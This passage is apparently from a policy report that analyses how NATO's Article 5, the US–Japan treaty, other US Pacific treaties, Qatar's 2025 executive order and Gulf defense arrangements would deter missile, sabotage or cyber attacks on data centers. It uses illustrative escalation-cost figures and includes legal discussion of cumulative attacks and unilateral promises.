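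Leaving the threshold for a collective response vague raises the expected penalty for smaller attacks and lowers it for larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that severity runs from 0 to 100 and that a collective response would impose a penalty of 100 units on the attacker. If NATO announced a threshold of 40 and the attacker believed it, the attacker would expect no penalty for an attack of severity 30 and the full 100 for one of severity 50. If NATO announced nothing and the attacker thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, the expected penalty would be 25 for the smaller attack and 75 for the larger one.

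Critics doubt that adversaries stay so uncertain. Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian ambassador writing for the think tank CEPA, warns that unless NATO takes a clear position, adversaries may conclude that they can act without consequence. He points to the Baltic Sea, where he counts 11 cables sabotaged since October 2023, including one damaged after NATO increased its patrols. He wants NATO to clarify what would trigger a collective response, such as whether cutting every power cable to a member would count. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, told Reuters in 2022 that ambiguity might still be right, but that the West had not made its red lines clear enough to Russia or to its own public.

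The critics' case gets stronger over time because attackers learn. In the example, if NATO lets several attacks of severity 30 pass, the attacker can infer that the threshold is above 30, and the expected cost of the next such attack falls from 25 toward zero. Russia has had many chances to learn this way. In July 2026, the EU accused Russia's security service of directing groups that had sabotaged critical infrastructure and broken into government networks in at least nine EU countries. Britain's foreign secretary said the Russian state had struck Poland's power grid in midwinter. Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex* reports that the EU responded with sanctions.

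Prucková observed in 2022 that Russia had kept its cyberattacks on NATO members limited. Both sides of the argument over the vague threshold can cite this record, since the vagueness may have deterred a catastrophic attack while encouraging a steady run of smaller ones. Nobody can know, though, whether Russia would otherwise have made larger attacks. Smaller attacks matter a good deal for a data center, because an intruder can interrupt a training run or damage a transformer without doing anything that looks like war.

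A precise threshold would also have drawbacks. The allies would have to agree on it, then respond whenever an attack crossed it or lose credibility. A NATO official told Reuters that a collective response could range from diplomatic and economic sanctions to cyber measures and conventional forces, and members can use the milder measures without invoking Article 5. Promising specific measures of that kind might help deter small attacks without committing 32 countries to war over a data center.

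### Adding up small attacks

The word "cumulative" in NATO's texts draws on the legal doctrine of *accumulation of events*, also known as *Nadelstichtaktik* (German for "needle-prick tactics"). Under this doctrine, related attacks with a shared purpose may together amount to an armed attack, even if each is too small to be one alone. Without it, an adversary could do any amount of damage without committing an armed attack, as long as each attack was small enough.

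Brigadier General Paul Ducheine of NATO's Defense College tests how far the idea might stretch in the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). He imagines three incidents on December 7, 2031:

- A corrupted iPhone update disables a payment system that more than a third of Europeans use, and riots break out in several cities.
- Ransomware stops trains across the continent, and a collision kills several people.
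- Power fails in Stockholm in winter, along with the backup link to Denmark.

The evidence in Ducheine's scenario points to different actors. The update came through Belarusian internet addresses, a Chechen hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence wrote the ransomware, and police arrested three saboteurs carrying Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers. Ducheine thinks each incident alone would probably fall short of an armed attack. In the scenario, the Council adds them together and invokes Article 5 for the second time in NATO's history.

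To reach that decision, the Council has to combine separate attacks, victims and attackers. Existing doctrine gives some support for combining attacks by one state on another. The treaty helps justify combining victims, since the allies have already agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Combining attackers is the boldest step. Ducheine would allow it where they share a goal or belong to a coordinated campaign, but he concedes that proving such a link may be hard and slow, and that such a decision would be a significant shift in the law.

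Even the first step is uncertain. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice found no armed attack on the United States, whether it considered the attacks on shipping separately or together. Kumar and colleagues report a concern that governments could combine any number of minor cyber incidents to justify a war.

For data centers, the doctrine would matter most in a slow campaign. Suppose a hostile state wiped servers in Britain in March, burned a substation beside a Norwegian site in June and cut a cable to a Danish one in September. Each host would probably treat its own loss as a crime or an accident. The allies could treat the three as one attack only if they pooled their evidence and showed that the same state, or a coordinated group, was behind them. The attacker would see a greater risk of escalation in the campaign than in its separate parts only if it expected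 the allies to link them. Political agreement might be easier than it first appears. The Canadian diplomat David Angell told a parliamentary committee that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 without a joint public attribution, according to openparliament.ca, although the decision would still need consensus.

### Would the United States keep its promise?

The United States is still bound by the treaty promise it made to Norway in 1949, but since 2025 people have doubted whether President Trump would honor it.

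Before NATO's June 2025 summit in The Hague, it was unclear whether President Trump would commit to Article 5 at all, Drummond (2025) reported in *Article 5*. He and the other leaders then declared an "ironclad commitment" to collective defense in the summit text, which Ukrinform's *NATO reaffirms Article 5 commitment* quotes.

The Iran war reopened the question. On June 22, 2026, Trump said he could refuse to help NATO countries as payback for their lack of support in the war (Oduah, 2026, *Trump threatens to not help NATO countries if asked*). In early July, he called it "ridiculous" for the United States to keep supporting the alliance at its current level. Days later in Ankara, he joined the other leaders in a second "ironclad" pledge. A participant told the Saudi newspaper Okaz that Trump had assured the allies in the closed session that the United States wanted to stay. *NATO After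 Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, judged that the Europeans had avoided a public argument with him, which was their unspoken aim, but it also described a declining American role that they were spending more to replace.

On November 25, Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Mar-a-Lago, in a meeting that NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) called "outstanding". A week later, reporters asked Trump whether the United States was ready to defend its allies under Article 5. He gave no direct answer and talked about how much more they now spend on defense, according to Zakharova (2026), in *Трамп не дал прямого ответа на вопрос о готовности защищать страны НАТО*, a report for the Russian state news outlet Vesti. Russian state media have an interest in making the alliance look weak, but an adversary in Moscow may be reading the same coverage.

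The formal commitments offer some assurance. Trump has endorsed Article 5 at two summits in a row, and a member must give a year's notice to leave the treaty. But a president who wanted to do very little would not need to leave, because Article 5 lets each ally decide what action is necessary. His remarks are therefore directly relevant to r_p, even though they have no legal effect.

They may also affect some hosts more than others. Trump's complaint in 2026 was about allies that did not help him against Iran. An adversary that takes the threat to punish those allies seriously should expect a weaker American response for a country that restricted its bases than for one that opened them. The risk of escalation could then differ between two hosts with identical treaty status. However, this expectation depends on Trump's mood, which a missile strike on a NATO capital's data centers might change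 overnight.

The other allies partly make up for doubts about an American response. Suppose that the United States could do 100 units of damage to an attacker and the other allies 40, and that the attacker sees an 80 percent chance that those allies would respond. If its estimate of the chance of an American response fell from 90 percent to 60, the escalation cost would drop from 122 units to 92, or by about a quarter. For a host that relied on the United States alone, it would drop by a third. The other allies' share may be growing, since the European allies and Canada raised their core defense spending by more than $139 billion in 2025, according to the Ankara declaration. Britain and France also control their own nuclear weapons. And NATO has stationed multinational ground forces in eight countries on its eastern side, from Estonia to Bulgaria, where an attack on the host could quickly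 involve several allies' troops.

Zakharova reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the EU was preparing a new instrument for responding to attacks too small to trigger Article 5. Norway, Britain and Turkey are NATO members outside the EU, so their data centers may gain little from the instrument.

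## What does the US–Japan treaty promise, and how do other Pacific treaties compare?

Japan's only defense treaty is with the United States. If missiles hit a data center outside Tokyo, no other country would have a treaty duty to help, so the attacker's risk of escalation would depend on what the United States did and what Japan could do for itself.

The United States and Japan signed the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) in Washington on January 19, 1960. It replaced a 1951 treaty that let American forces stay in Japan without clearly obliging the United States to defend the country. President Eisenhower sent the new treaty to the Senate in March with a *Message from the President of the United States* (1960). The Senate consented, and the treaty took effect on June 23.

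### Territory and bases

Under Article V of the US–Japan treaty, each country recognizes that an armed attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own peace and safety. Each also declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in line with its own constitution. The article sets no minimum response, so the United States could answer a strike with bombers, sanctions or a shipment of interceptors, as it could under NATO's Article 5.

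The US–Japan treaty covers attacks in territory that Japan administers, regardless of who owns the target. An Amazon data center in Osaka therefore has the same coverage as one owned by the Japanese company SoftBank there. If an adversary struck a SoftBank data center in Texas, Japan would have no treaty duty to act. Like NATO's treaty, this one doesn't define "armed attack."

The treaty refers to administration because Japan did not control all the territory it considered its own. In 1960 the United States still governed Okinawa. The *Agreed Minute to the Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), which accompanied the treaty, records Japan's claim to "residual sovereignty" over such islands, but the two sides agreed only to consult if the islands were attacked. Article V began to cover Okinawa when the United States returned it in 1972. The same wording now covers the Senkaku Islands,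 which Japan administers and China claims, but not the islands north of Hokkaido that Russia holds and Japan claims. These distinctions don't affect the big data center clusters around Tokyo and Osaka, which are on undisputed territory.

Article VI lets American land, air and naval forces use bases in Japan, both for Japan's own security and for peace and security in "the Far East". A war over Taiwan could therefore involve bases near Tokyo before anyone had attacked Japan. In notes exchanged alongside the treaty, the United States agreed to consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from bases in Japan for any purpose other than defending the country. A government that wanted to stay out of a war could then object.

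Because Article V covers attacks on "either Party," an attack on an American base in Japan would oblige Japan, as well as the United States, to act.

### Cyberattacks under Article V

The treaty's drafters had missiles and landing craft in mind. But in April 2019, the two countries' foreign and defense ministers affirmed in a *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019) that a cyberattack could "in certain circumstances" be an armed attack under Article V. The two governments would decide case by case after close consultation.

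The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, says the 2019 statement echoes NATO's position. Both texts take a case-by-case approach and set no threshold. But the 2019 statement lacks the language on cumulative attacks that NATO adopted two years later. An adversary that wiped servers at one Japanese site after another would therefore have less reason to fear that the allies would treat the series as a single attack, although the treaty doesn't prevent them from doing so.

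The ministers also stressed that each country is responsible, as a priority, for protecting its own networks and critical infrastructure. A South China Morning Post report on the 2019 statement gave facilities of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, as an example of a possible target. The argument for including a commercial server hall is less obvious, but it would be much stronger if hospitals or the power grid failed along with the hall.

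Japan and the United States decide separately, not through a joint body, whether Japan faces an armed attack. Japan's cabinet makes that determination and seeks approval from the Diet, the country's parliament, though in an emergency the approval can come afterward. In the United States, the president decides, with whatever role Congress insists on. Officials and commanders consult through a coordination mechanism that the two governments set up in 2015. The treaty has no procedure for settling a disagreement if Japan judges a cyberattack to be an armed attack and the United States does not.

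American ownership could matter at this stage because the company that runs the data center holds much of the evidence about an intrusion, and its security staff may work in Seattle. The United States could then learn who was responsible before Japan did, and have more influence over whether the two governments accused anyone.

In January 2023, the ministers added to the 2019 language, saying that attacks to, from or within space could also lead them to invoke Article V. This would matter for a data center that relied on satellite links. At *The 11th Japan-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2026), held in Washington that summer, the governments agreed to share information on threats to critical infrastructure and to develop secure cloud systems built on trusted technology. Their published account does not mention Article V. For now, this cooperation does more to help a data center in Japan detect intruders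 than to deter them with the threat of retaliation.

### How the treaty differs from NATO's

Article V of the US–Japan treaty is more restrained than NATO's pledge to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, since each side recognizes only that an attack would be "dangerous" to it. That wording goes back to President Monroe's 1823 warning to European powers against expanding in the Americas. American diplomats revived it for their Pacific treaties in the 1950s after senators worried that NATO's wording might take decisions about war away from Congress. In practice, both treaties leave the choice of response to the president, so an adversary probably shouldn't infer much from the difference.

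The number of parties matters more, because NATO needs 32 governments to agree on a collective response, while Japan and the United States need only agree with each other. But Japan has no other ally committed by treaty to defend it. If an adversary became convinced that the United States would stay out, it would face no British or French commitment to defend Japan.

The duties are also unequal. Every NATO member owes help to the others, including the United States. Japan owes help only when the attack happens on territory it administers, and in return for US protection it provides bases under Article VI. President Trump complained in March 2025 that the United States must protect Japan while Japan need not protect the United States. He was right about Article V, but he left out the bases, which the United States would find very hard to replace. It has about 35,700 troops in Japan, more than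 in any other foreign country.

### When Japan itself may use force

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war. Japanese governments have long interpreted it as permitting the minimum force needed for self-defense, which until 2014 they took to mean defense only against an attack on Japan itself. A cabinet decision that year and laws passed in 2015 allowed force in a second case, a *survival-threatening situation*, in which an attack on a country with close ties to Japan threatens Japan's own survival and clearly endangers its people's lives and freedoms. Even then, Japan may use force only if it has no other suitable means, and only as much as it needs.

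Japan's government would not need the 2015 laws to respond to a missile strike on a data center in Japan, because it could treat the strike as an attack on the country. It would struggle to argue that a strike on an American company's data center in Seoul or Manila threatened Japan's survival. The laws are most likely to matter in a war over Taiwan, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has said could be a survival-threatening situation. News On Japan's *Takaichi, Trump Confirm Alliance Unity* reports that Beijing reacted strongly to her remark. If she or a successor acted on it, Japan could be fighting China before any missile hit Japan.

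The requirement of minimum force limits C_h, the damage the host would do in return. A Japanese government would struggle to justify a broad punitive campaign over the loss of a few buildings. But C_h is probably rising. In December 2022, Japan decided to acquire weapons that could hit an enemy's launch sites, including American Tomahawk cruise missiles. These limits could change again because Japan is also rewriting its national security and defense strategies, on which its officials briefed the Americans in June 2026.

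### South Korea, the Philippines and Australia

The United States has similar treaties with South Korea, the Philippines and Australia. All of them contain nearly the same promise as the treaty with Japan, that an armed attack would be dangerous to each party's own peace and safety and that each would act to meet the common danger through its constitutional processes. The treaties differ in the area they cover and in what the governments have since added about cyberattacks.

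| Host and treaty | Where the attack must occur | Position on cyberattacks | American forces in the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960 | Territory that Japan administers | Could be an armed attack, case by case (2019) | About 35,700 |
| South Korea, 1953 | Territory in the Pacific area that either party administers | Governments agreed to discuss how the treaty applies (2023) | About 28,500 in 2025 |
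| Philippines, 1951 | Either party's home territory and Pacific islands; also its forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | Guidelines list cyberspace among the domains where threats may arise (2023) | Rotating units |
| Australia, 1951 (the ANZUS treaty) | As for the Philippines | Governments would consult and choose a response (2011) | Rotating units, including Marines in Darwin |

US defense treaties cover a data center in Seoul, Manila or Sydney, whoever owns it. The ANZUS treaty also covers one in Perth, even though Perth is on the Indian Ocean, because it includes all of each party's home territory. New Zealand also signed ANZUS, but the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over visits by nuclear ships.

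When the US Senate approved the Korean treaty, it added an unusual understanding that the United States would have to help only against an external armed attack on territory it recognizes as lawfully South Korean. North Korean missiles would clearly meet this test, but a fire set by local saboteurs at a substation might not, unless investigators could show that a foreign state had sent them.

The Philippine treaty covers more than land. In the 2023 guidelines, the two governments confirmed that its promise extends to coast guard vessels anywhere in the South China Sea. They also called for better protection of critical infrastructure, but did not declare that a cyberattack could trigger the treaty. The treaty therefore covers an attack on a patrol boat more clearly than a cyberattack on a data center.

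The US promise to Australia on cyberattacks is also weaker on paper than its promise to Japan. In 2011, the American and Australian governments agreed that if a cyberattack threatened either country's security, they would "consult together and determine appropriate options". This is like a consultation agreement attached to a full defense treaty. Australia could still argue that a destructive cyberattack was an armed attack under ANZUS, and its close intelligence ties with the United States would help it identify the attacker. For an adversary comparing servers in Sydney with servers in Tokyo, each country's political relationship with the United States would be a better guide to the likely American response than the difference in wording.

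### American statements and Japanese doubts

American officials have often restated the promise to Japan in 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Defense Chiefs Affirm Deeper Cooperation over China* (2026) reports that the two defense chiefs met in Singapore on May 30. They agreed to speed up joint production of SM-3 Block 2A interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and to strengthen defenses in Japan's southwestern islands. Asked about concerns that the United States was pulling back from East Asia, Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called the American commitment "unwavering".

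American officials reaffirmed in the *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026) that the United States would defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, including nuclear weapons. Ministers had used almost the same words in 2019. The nuclear commitment can do little to protect a data center, because few adversaries would believe an American president would start a nuclear war over one. Threats of conventional strikes and sanctions are the credible ones.

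CNA's *US stresses backing for Japan, Korea and Taiwan ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the United States repeated its commitment to defend Japan and South Korea on September 21. Three days later, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington and called the United States and China "allies" in the Second World War. Xi recalled their joint fight against Japan. Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi responded that Japan and the United States are "now allies with the highest mutual trust", according to The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues* (2026). The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026) reported that Trump met the leaders of Japan, India and Australia in Manila in November and praised their close coordination on regional security. He then went to a summit in China.

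Official reassurances like these are weak evidence about r_p, the chance that the patron retaliates, because officials repeat them at nearly every meeting. An adversary would learn much more from a meeting where they left the promise out.

The main doubts come from Trump's dealings with China. Before the September summit, American allies in Asia feared that he might weaken support for Taiwan in exchange for an economic deal, according to The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). He had called arms sales to Taiwan a "negotiating chip". Taiwan has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980, so a concession over Taiwan would not break a promise to Japan, but it could lead China to think that American commitments in the region were negotiable.

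Other doubts concern American attention and resources. In August, the Russian outlet Lenta.ru summarized a Politico report that Japan was losing confidence in America's long-term commitment because of the conflict with Iran and cuts to American exercises with South Korea. In September, the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated an article from the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, which reported that 77 percent of people polled did not expect the United States to defend Japan. Asahi Shimbun had found the same share in a poll of Japanese voters in spring 2025. The Asahi poll suggests that the doubts are real, but they are only indirect evidence, since Japanese voters know no more than an adversary does about what an American president would do.

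Japan has avoided one complaint Trump made against several European allies, because the bases it provides are central to American operations in Asia. A president who cared little about Japan itself would still have reason to protect those bases.

### Why bases raise the cost in peacetime and the danger in war

In peacetime, the American bases make a strike on Japan riskier for an attacker because they raise both the chance of a response and the damage it could do. A missile aimed at a data center could go astray and kill Americans, particularly around Tokyo. Yokota Air Base, the headquarters of American forces in Japan, is in the city's western suburbs, and an American aircraft carrier has its home port at Yokosuka, to the south. American radars and ships would help trace the launch, and aircraft already in Japan could respond within hours.

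Once a war with the United States has begun, the same bases are among the attacker's first targets. Chinese planners would want to stop aircraft from taking off and ships from reloading, whatever they thought of Japan. Missiles that missed the bases could hit data centers nearby. Even a data center far from any base could lose power if the attacker struck the grid that supplied the bases.

The added escalation cost of hitting a Japanese data center would fall in stages as the war spread. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

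- **In peacetime**, China expects 90 units of damage from the United States and 16 from Japan if it destroys the site, so the added cost is 106.
- **In a war over Taiwan that Japan has stayed out of**, China is already suffering heavy American attacks. The strike brings only 5 more units from the United States directly. But it probably brings Japan into the war, which adds 16 units from Japanese forces and another 9 from American missions that Japan had refused to allow from its bases. The added cost is 30.
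- **After China has bombed bases in Japan**, both countries are already fighting, and the added cost might be 5.

The treaty and the data center stay the same at each stage. In the second stage, most of the remaining protection comes from Japan's ability to join the war, so China would have good reason not to attack Japan while Japan stayed neutral.

Japan would then have to decide whether to let American forces fly combat missions from its territory. Refusing might keep Chinese missiles away from Tokyo for a time, but it would risk the kind of anger Trump directed at NATO members over their bases during the Iran war. Allowing the missions would give China a strong military reason to attack the bases in Japan at once.

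China would still have to choose whether to fire its limited supply of missiles at data centers or at runways, fuel depots and radars. A commander who needed every missile to close an airfield would be unlikely to fire one at a data center unless American or Japanese forces were using it.

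## What has the United States promised its Gulf partners?

No Gulf state has a ratified defense treaty with the United States, although Saudi Arabia has sought one for years. The Gulf hosts have a mix of cooperation agreements and partner designations. Qatar also has the strongest American promise in the region, an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2025. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts the region's best-known AI project, Stargate UAE, has no comparable promise.

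### How Qatar got its order

On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed a meeting in Doha, Qatar's capital, where senior Hamas officials had gathered to discuss a Gaza ceasefire proposal that Trump had endorsed. The strike killed six people but missed its intended targets. Qatar got no warning from the United States, even though it hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East.

Qatar suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas, then asked for an Israeli apology and an American assurance that Israel would not attack again. It got both on September 29, when Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu apologized to his Qatari counterpart by phone from the Oval Office and Trump signed the order. CSIS notes that Netanyahu said only that Israel had "no plan" to violate Qatar's sovereignty again, and argues that the order effectively closed that loophole.

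The order names no attacker, so it applies to Iran as much as to Israel. But the United States could hurt Israel badly by withholding weapons. It has long imposed heavy sanctions on Iran, so its threat against Iran depends much more on force.

### What the order says

The first section of the White House's Executive Order 14353, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, makes it American policy to "guarantee" Qatar's security and territorial integrity against external attack. No earlier American defense promise had used the word "guarantee." The second section contains the commitments.

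Under an executive order, the United States "shall regard" any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. The order doesn't define "armed attack", so the dispute over how serious an attack must be to qualify applies here too. The word "sovereignty" was probably included because of Israel's strike on Doha, since Netanyahu used the same word in his apology.

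If such an attack happens, the United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures". The order lists diplomacy and economic pressure first, then military force if necessary. The response must defend both countries' interests and "restore peace and stability". A president who wanted to stay out of a war could argue that a ceasefire would restore peace better than bombing. Sanctions alone could also satisfy the order, as they could satisfy a treaty.

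The order then directs the defense secretary to maintain joint contingency planning with Qatar for a fast response to "any foreign aggression". This phrase is broader than "armed attack", so planners could prepare for sabotage or a cyberattack at a data center even if neither would trigger the promise to respond. The planning clause also applies even before an attack, so it may do more for Qatar day to day than the clauses around it.

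The order's last provisions, which are standard for executive orders, narrow the promise. Officials must carry out the order within existing law and with the money Congress provides, and nobody gains a right to enforce it against the United States. A cloud company whose data center was destroyed could not use the order to sue the American government for failing to defend it.

### Does "critical infrastructure" include an American data center?

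Microsoft and Google both run cloud regions in Qatar. A missile strike on one of their buildings would be an attack on Qatari territory, so the order would apply regardless of who owned the building or whether it counted as critical infrastructure. The phrase "critical infrastructure" matters more for attacks that don't damage the territory, such as malware, or that hit something outside it, such as an undersea cable.

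The order does not define infrastructure "of the State of Qatar", which could mean what the Qatari state owns or what the country depends on. The second reading is closer to American usage. A 2001 American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "physical or virtual", so vital that losing them would cripple national security, the economy or public health. Private companies own much of what that definition covers in the United States.

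On this reading, an American-owned data center that runs Qatar's banks or hospital records would qualify. The case for one that trains AI models for customers in California would be weaker, even if its chips were worth far more, because Qatar would function much the same without it.

The Qatar order is broader than the North Atlantic Treaty in one respect, because it mentions infrastructure. The treaty mentions territory, forces, ships and aircraft, and the allies brought in critical infrastructure only through later summit texts. Under the order, however, an attack on infrastructure must still be an armed attack. The United States has told NATO's members and Japan that a cyberattack can meet that test, but the order contains no such statement. A president could easily cite the word "infrastructure" to justify responding to a crippling cyberattack, but could also decide that no armed attack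 had taken place.

### What a president can promise alone

Before 2025, American presidents sent promises like the one in the Qatar order to the Senate as treaties. The Senate's 1969 National Commitments Resolution, which Just Security quotes, defines a national commitment as a promise to help a foreign country with American forces or money, either immediately or "upon the happening of certain events". Under the resolution, such a commitment can be made only through a treaty, a statute or a joint decision by both houses of Congress. The Qatar order fits this definition but was not made in any of these ways.

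The resolution records only "the sense of the Senate", which has no legal force. Senators reacted mildly to the order in 2025. Trump probably could not have won a treaty vote. The process would have been slow, and many senators distrusted Qatar over its funding of Gaza under Hamas and its relations with Iran.

Just Security argues that defending Qatar would almost certainly require action by Congress, which has the power to declare war and controls funding. The argument is persuasive for a long campaign but less so for a first round of strikes, which presidents have often ordered alone, as Reagan did against Iran's oil platforms. Even a treaty would not authorize a president to send forces into combat under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, unless Congress had also passed a law that did. The missing Senate vote therefore probably affects how long the United States would fight for Qatar more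 than whether it would strike back.

The order also omits two phrases that limit American commitments in other treaties: the reference to constitutional processes in the treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and NATO's "as it deems necessary". But "lawful and appropriate" gives a president much the same freedom, even though the wording of the promise to Qatar is stricter than that of the promise to Norway, a NATO member. He could call an attack on Iran unlawful until Congress had voted, or decide that a diplomatic protest was the appropriate measure.

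Qatar made no public promise in return. Just Security finds this puzzling and considers whether Qatar made a private one, though publishing only the American side would be odd. The obvious benefit to the United States is access to Al Udeid, a base on which Qatar has spent more than $8 billion since 2003. But the order does not oblige Qatar to keep the base open.

A later president can revoke Qatar's order without Congress, whereas a 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO alone. Other defense treaties are less secure than they look, since President Carter ended the one with Taiwan without a Senate vote. A president is unlikely to revoke Qatar's order while the United States wants to keep Al Udeid. It is more likely that a president would leave the order in place but do very little under it.

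#### Can a one-sided promise bind a state?

In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration, without a treaty with another state. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and French leaders then announced that the atmospheric tests would end. The court ruled that these statements bound France, although nobody had promised it anything in exchange, because it found that France had intended to bind itself.

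Just Security finds some sign of that intention in the Qatar order, which repeatedly uses "shall", a word that usually marks a legal duty. The order also directs the Secretary of State to reaffirm the assurance to Qatar, so Trump was addressing a foreign government as well as his own officials.

The case against is at least as strong. An executive order instructs American agencies, and this one disclaims enforceable rights. The court also said in 1974 that it would narrowly interpret any declaration that limits a state's freedom of action. Qatar did not publicly treat the order as a contract. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Welcomes the Signing of the U.S. President’s Executive Order* (2025) repeats that the United States would regard an attack as a threat to itself, but does not mention the promise to respond.

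The order is therefore probably a political commitment, not a legal one. The difference would rarely matter in practice, because Qatar would have great difficulty getting a judge to hear its complaint. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case.

### Why the order could still deter an attack

The order could deter an adversary even if that adversary doubts it is binding. Trump signed it himself, so ignoring an attack on Qatar would embarrass him more directly than ignoring an attack on a country that an earlier president had promised to defend. Joint planning should also speed up an American response. And the United States has strong reasons to defend Qatar because Al Udeid is the regional headquarters of US Central Command.

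These effects could fade while a data center is still in use, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. Suppose an adversary sees an 80 percent chance that the United States would retaliate while he is in office. It also sees a 60 percent chance that the next president will honor the order, which would keep the chance of retaliation at 80 percent. Otherwise, that chance would drop to 40 percent. The adversary's estimate for the next presidency is then 64 percent. A treaty that held the chance at 80 percent under both presidents would protect a host better over the life of the building, even if the order and the treaty were equally credible today.

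AFP's *Qatar says Gulf cannot rely on US alone for security* (2026) reports that Qatar suffered heavy Iranian attacks during the 2026 war, especially on its energy infrastructure. These attacks are weak evidence about whether the order would deter an attack in peacetime, because they came during a war.

### What the other Gulf hosts have

Qatar's neighbors have much weaker promises from the United States:

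| Host | Instrument | Main terms | Does the United States promise to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order (2025) | The United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures" after an armed attack | Yes, though the president chooses how |
| Bahrain | Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement (2023) | The governments consult at senior levels after external aggression or a threat of it | No |
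| Saudi Arabia | Strategic defense agreement and Major Non-NATO Ally status (2025) | The agreement formalizes security cooperation | No explicit promise |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner status (2024) | Joint training, exercises and closer military cooperation | No |
| Kuwait | Defense cooperation agreement (1991) and Major Non-NATO Ally status | Reportedly, talks in a crisis and American use of Kuwaiti bases | No public promise |
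| Oman | Access agreement (1980) and a further agreement on ports (2019) | American forces may use certain Omani facilities | No |

The United States has an international agreement with Bahrain, so it would break a legal duty if it refused to meet after an attack, but that duty doesn't extend beyond talks. The U.S. executive order on Qatar promises far more but is legally weaker. An adversary would probably worry more about the order, because it fears the U.S. response rather than the legal form of the promise.

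Saudi Arabia came close to getting a similar promise. The Biden administration was willing to negotiate a defense treaty, partly on condition that Saudi Arabia establish normal relations with Israel, but the effort stalled. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, officials on both sides expected him to leave with a guarantee like Qatar's. He didn't get one, possibly because he was reluctant to join the Abraham Accords, the agreements under which the UAE and Bahrain had recognized Israel. Trump instead signed the defense agreement, offered F-35 fighter jets and said he would make the kingdom a Major Non-NATO Ally. The Saudis had reason to want a firmer commitment, because the United States had done little after a 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities and a 2022 attack on the UAE.

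The UAE has gained more from the United States in trade than in defense. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, welcomed an American decision in July to move the country into A5, a favored group for export controls. He also pointed out that the UAE is one of only two Major Defense Partners; the other is India. The new export status should make it easier for data centers in the UAE to obtain advanced American chips. More chips at a site raise V, the value of destroying it in the first section's inequality, but the export status adds nothing to the retaliation the United States has promised. The United States would have more to lose in an attack on the site, which might make it readier to respond, but an adversary could not be sure that it would.

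American access to a country's bases is a poor guide to what the United States has promised that country, as Kuwait and Oman show. Thousands of American troops have served in Kuwait since the United States and its partners drove out Iraq in 1991, and they could act as a tripwire force with or without a written promise. Oman mostly provides ports and airfields, and has often acted as a go-between with Iran. An adversary considering a strike on a data center in Oman would face neither an American promise to act nor a comparable American force.

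### What Gulf governments have sought since the war began

After six months of war, Gulf officials began to say openly that American protection was not enough. At a conference in Abu Dhabi on September 7, 2026, a spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry called the American alliance "very important" but insufficient, according to AFP. He said self-sufficiency was "the only way forward". Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026) reports that UAE officials also called for stronger Gulf defenses.

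Gulf leaders also feared what the United States might do in their defense. They met Trump in New York on September 22 while he was considering whether to "annihilate" Iran's government, and they had already talked him out of a major escalation once, according to *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026). They worried about both a wider war and weaker American protection. If an adversary expects a host that fears a wider war to plead for restraint after a strike on a data center, it will think American retaliation less likely, whatever the United States has promised.

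Gulf governments have also looked beyond the United States for protection. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan in September 2025, about a week after Israel's strike on Doha, though CSIS says the two had been planning it for months, if not years. On August 7, 2026, the two countries and Turkey signed the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement, which treats an armed attack on any of the three as an attack on all. KSL's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan have signed a key defense agreement* also quotes a Saudi statement that the agreement does not create a "military axis" and has no link to "nuclear endeavors". So, at least officially, Pakistan's nuclear weapons do not seem to protect Saudi data centers.

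Renewed fighting between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, soon tested the agreement. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Smaller GCC States Are Navigating the Mecca Defense Agreement* (2026) raised the question of whether the Saudis would call on their new allies. Pavithran's *Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey reaffirm joint defence pact under Mecca agreement* (2026) reports that the three countries' military chiefs met in Riyadh in September and reaffirmed the agreement. Turkey's parliament ratified it in early November. The Jerusalem Post's *Turkey, Qatar sign mutual defense agreement, Turkish presidency says* describes the ratification as clearing the way for Turkish military support. Saudi Arabia thus has a defense agreement approved by Turkey's parliament, but not one approved by the U.S. Congress.

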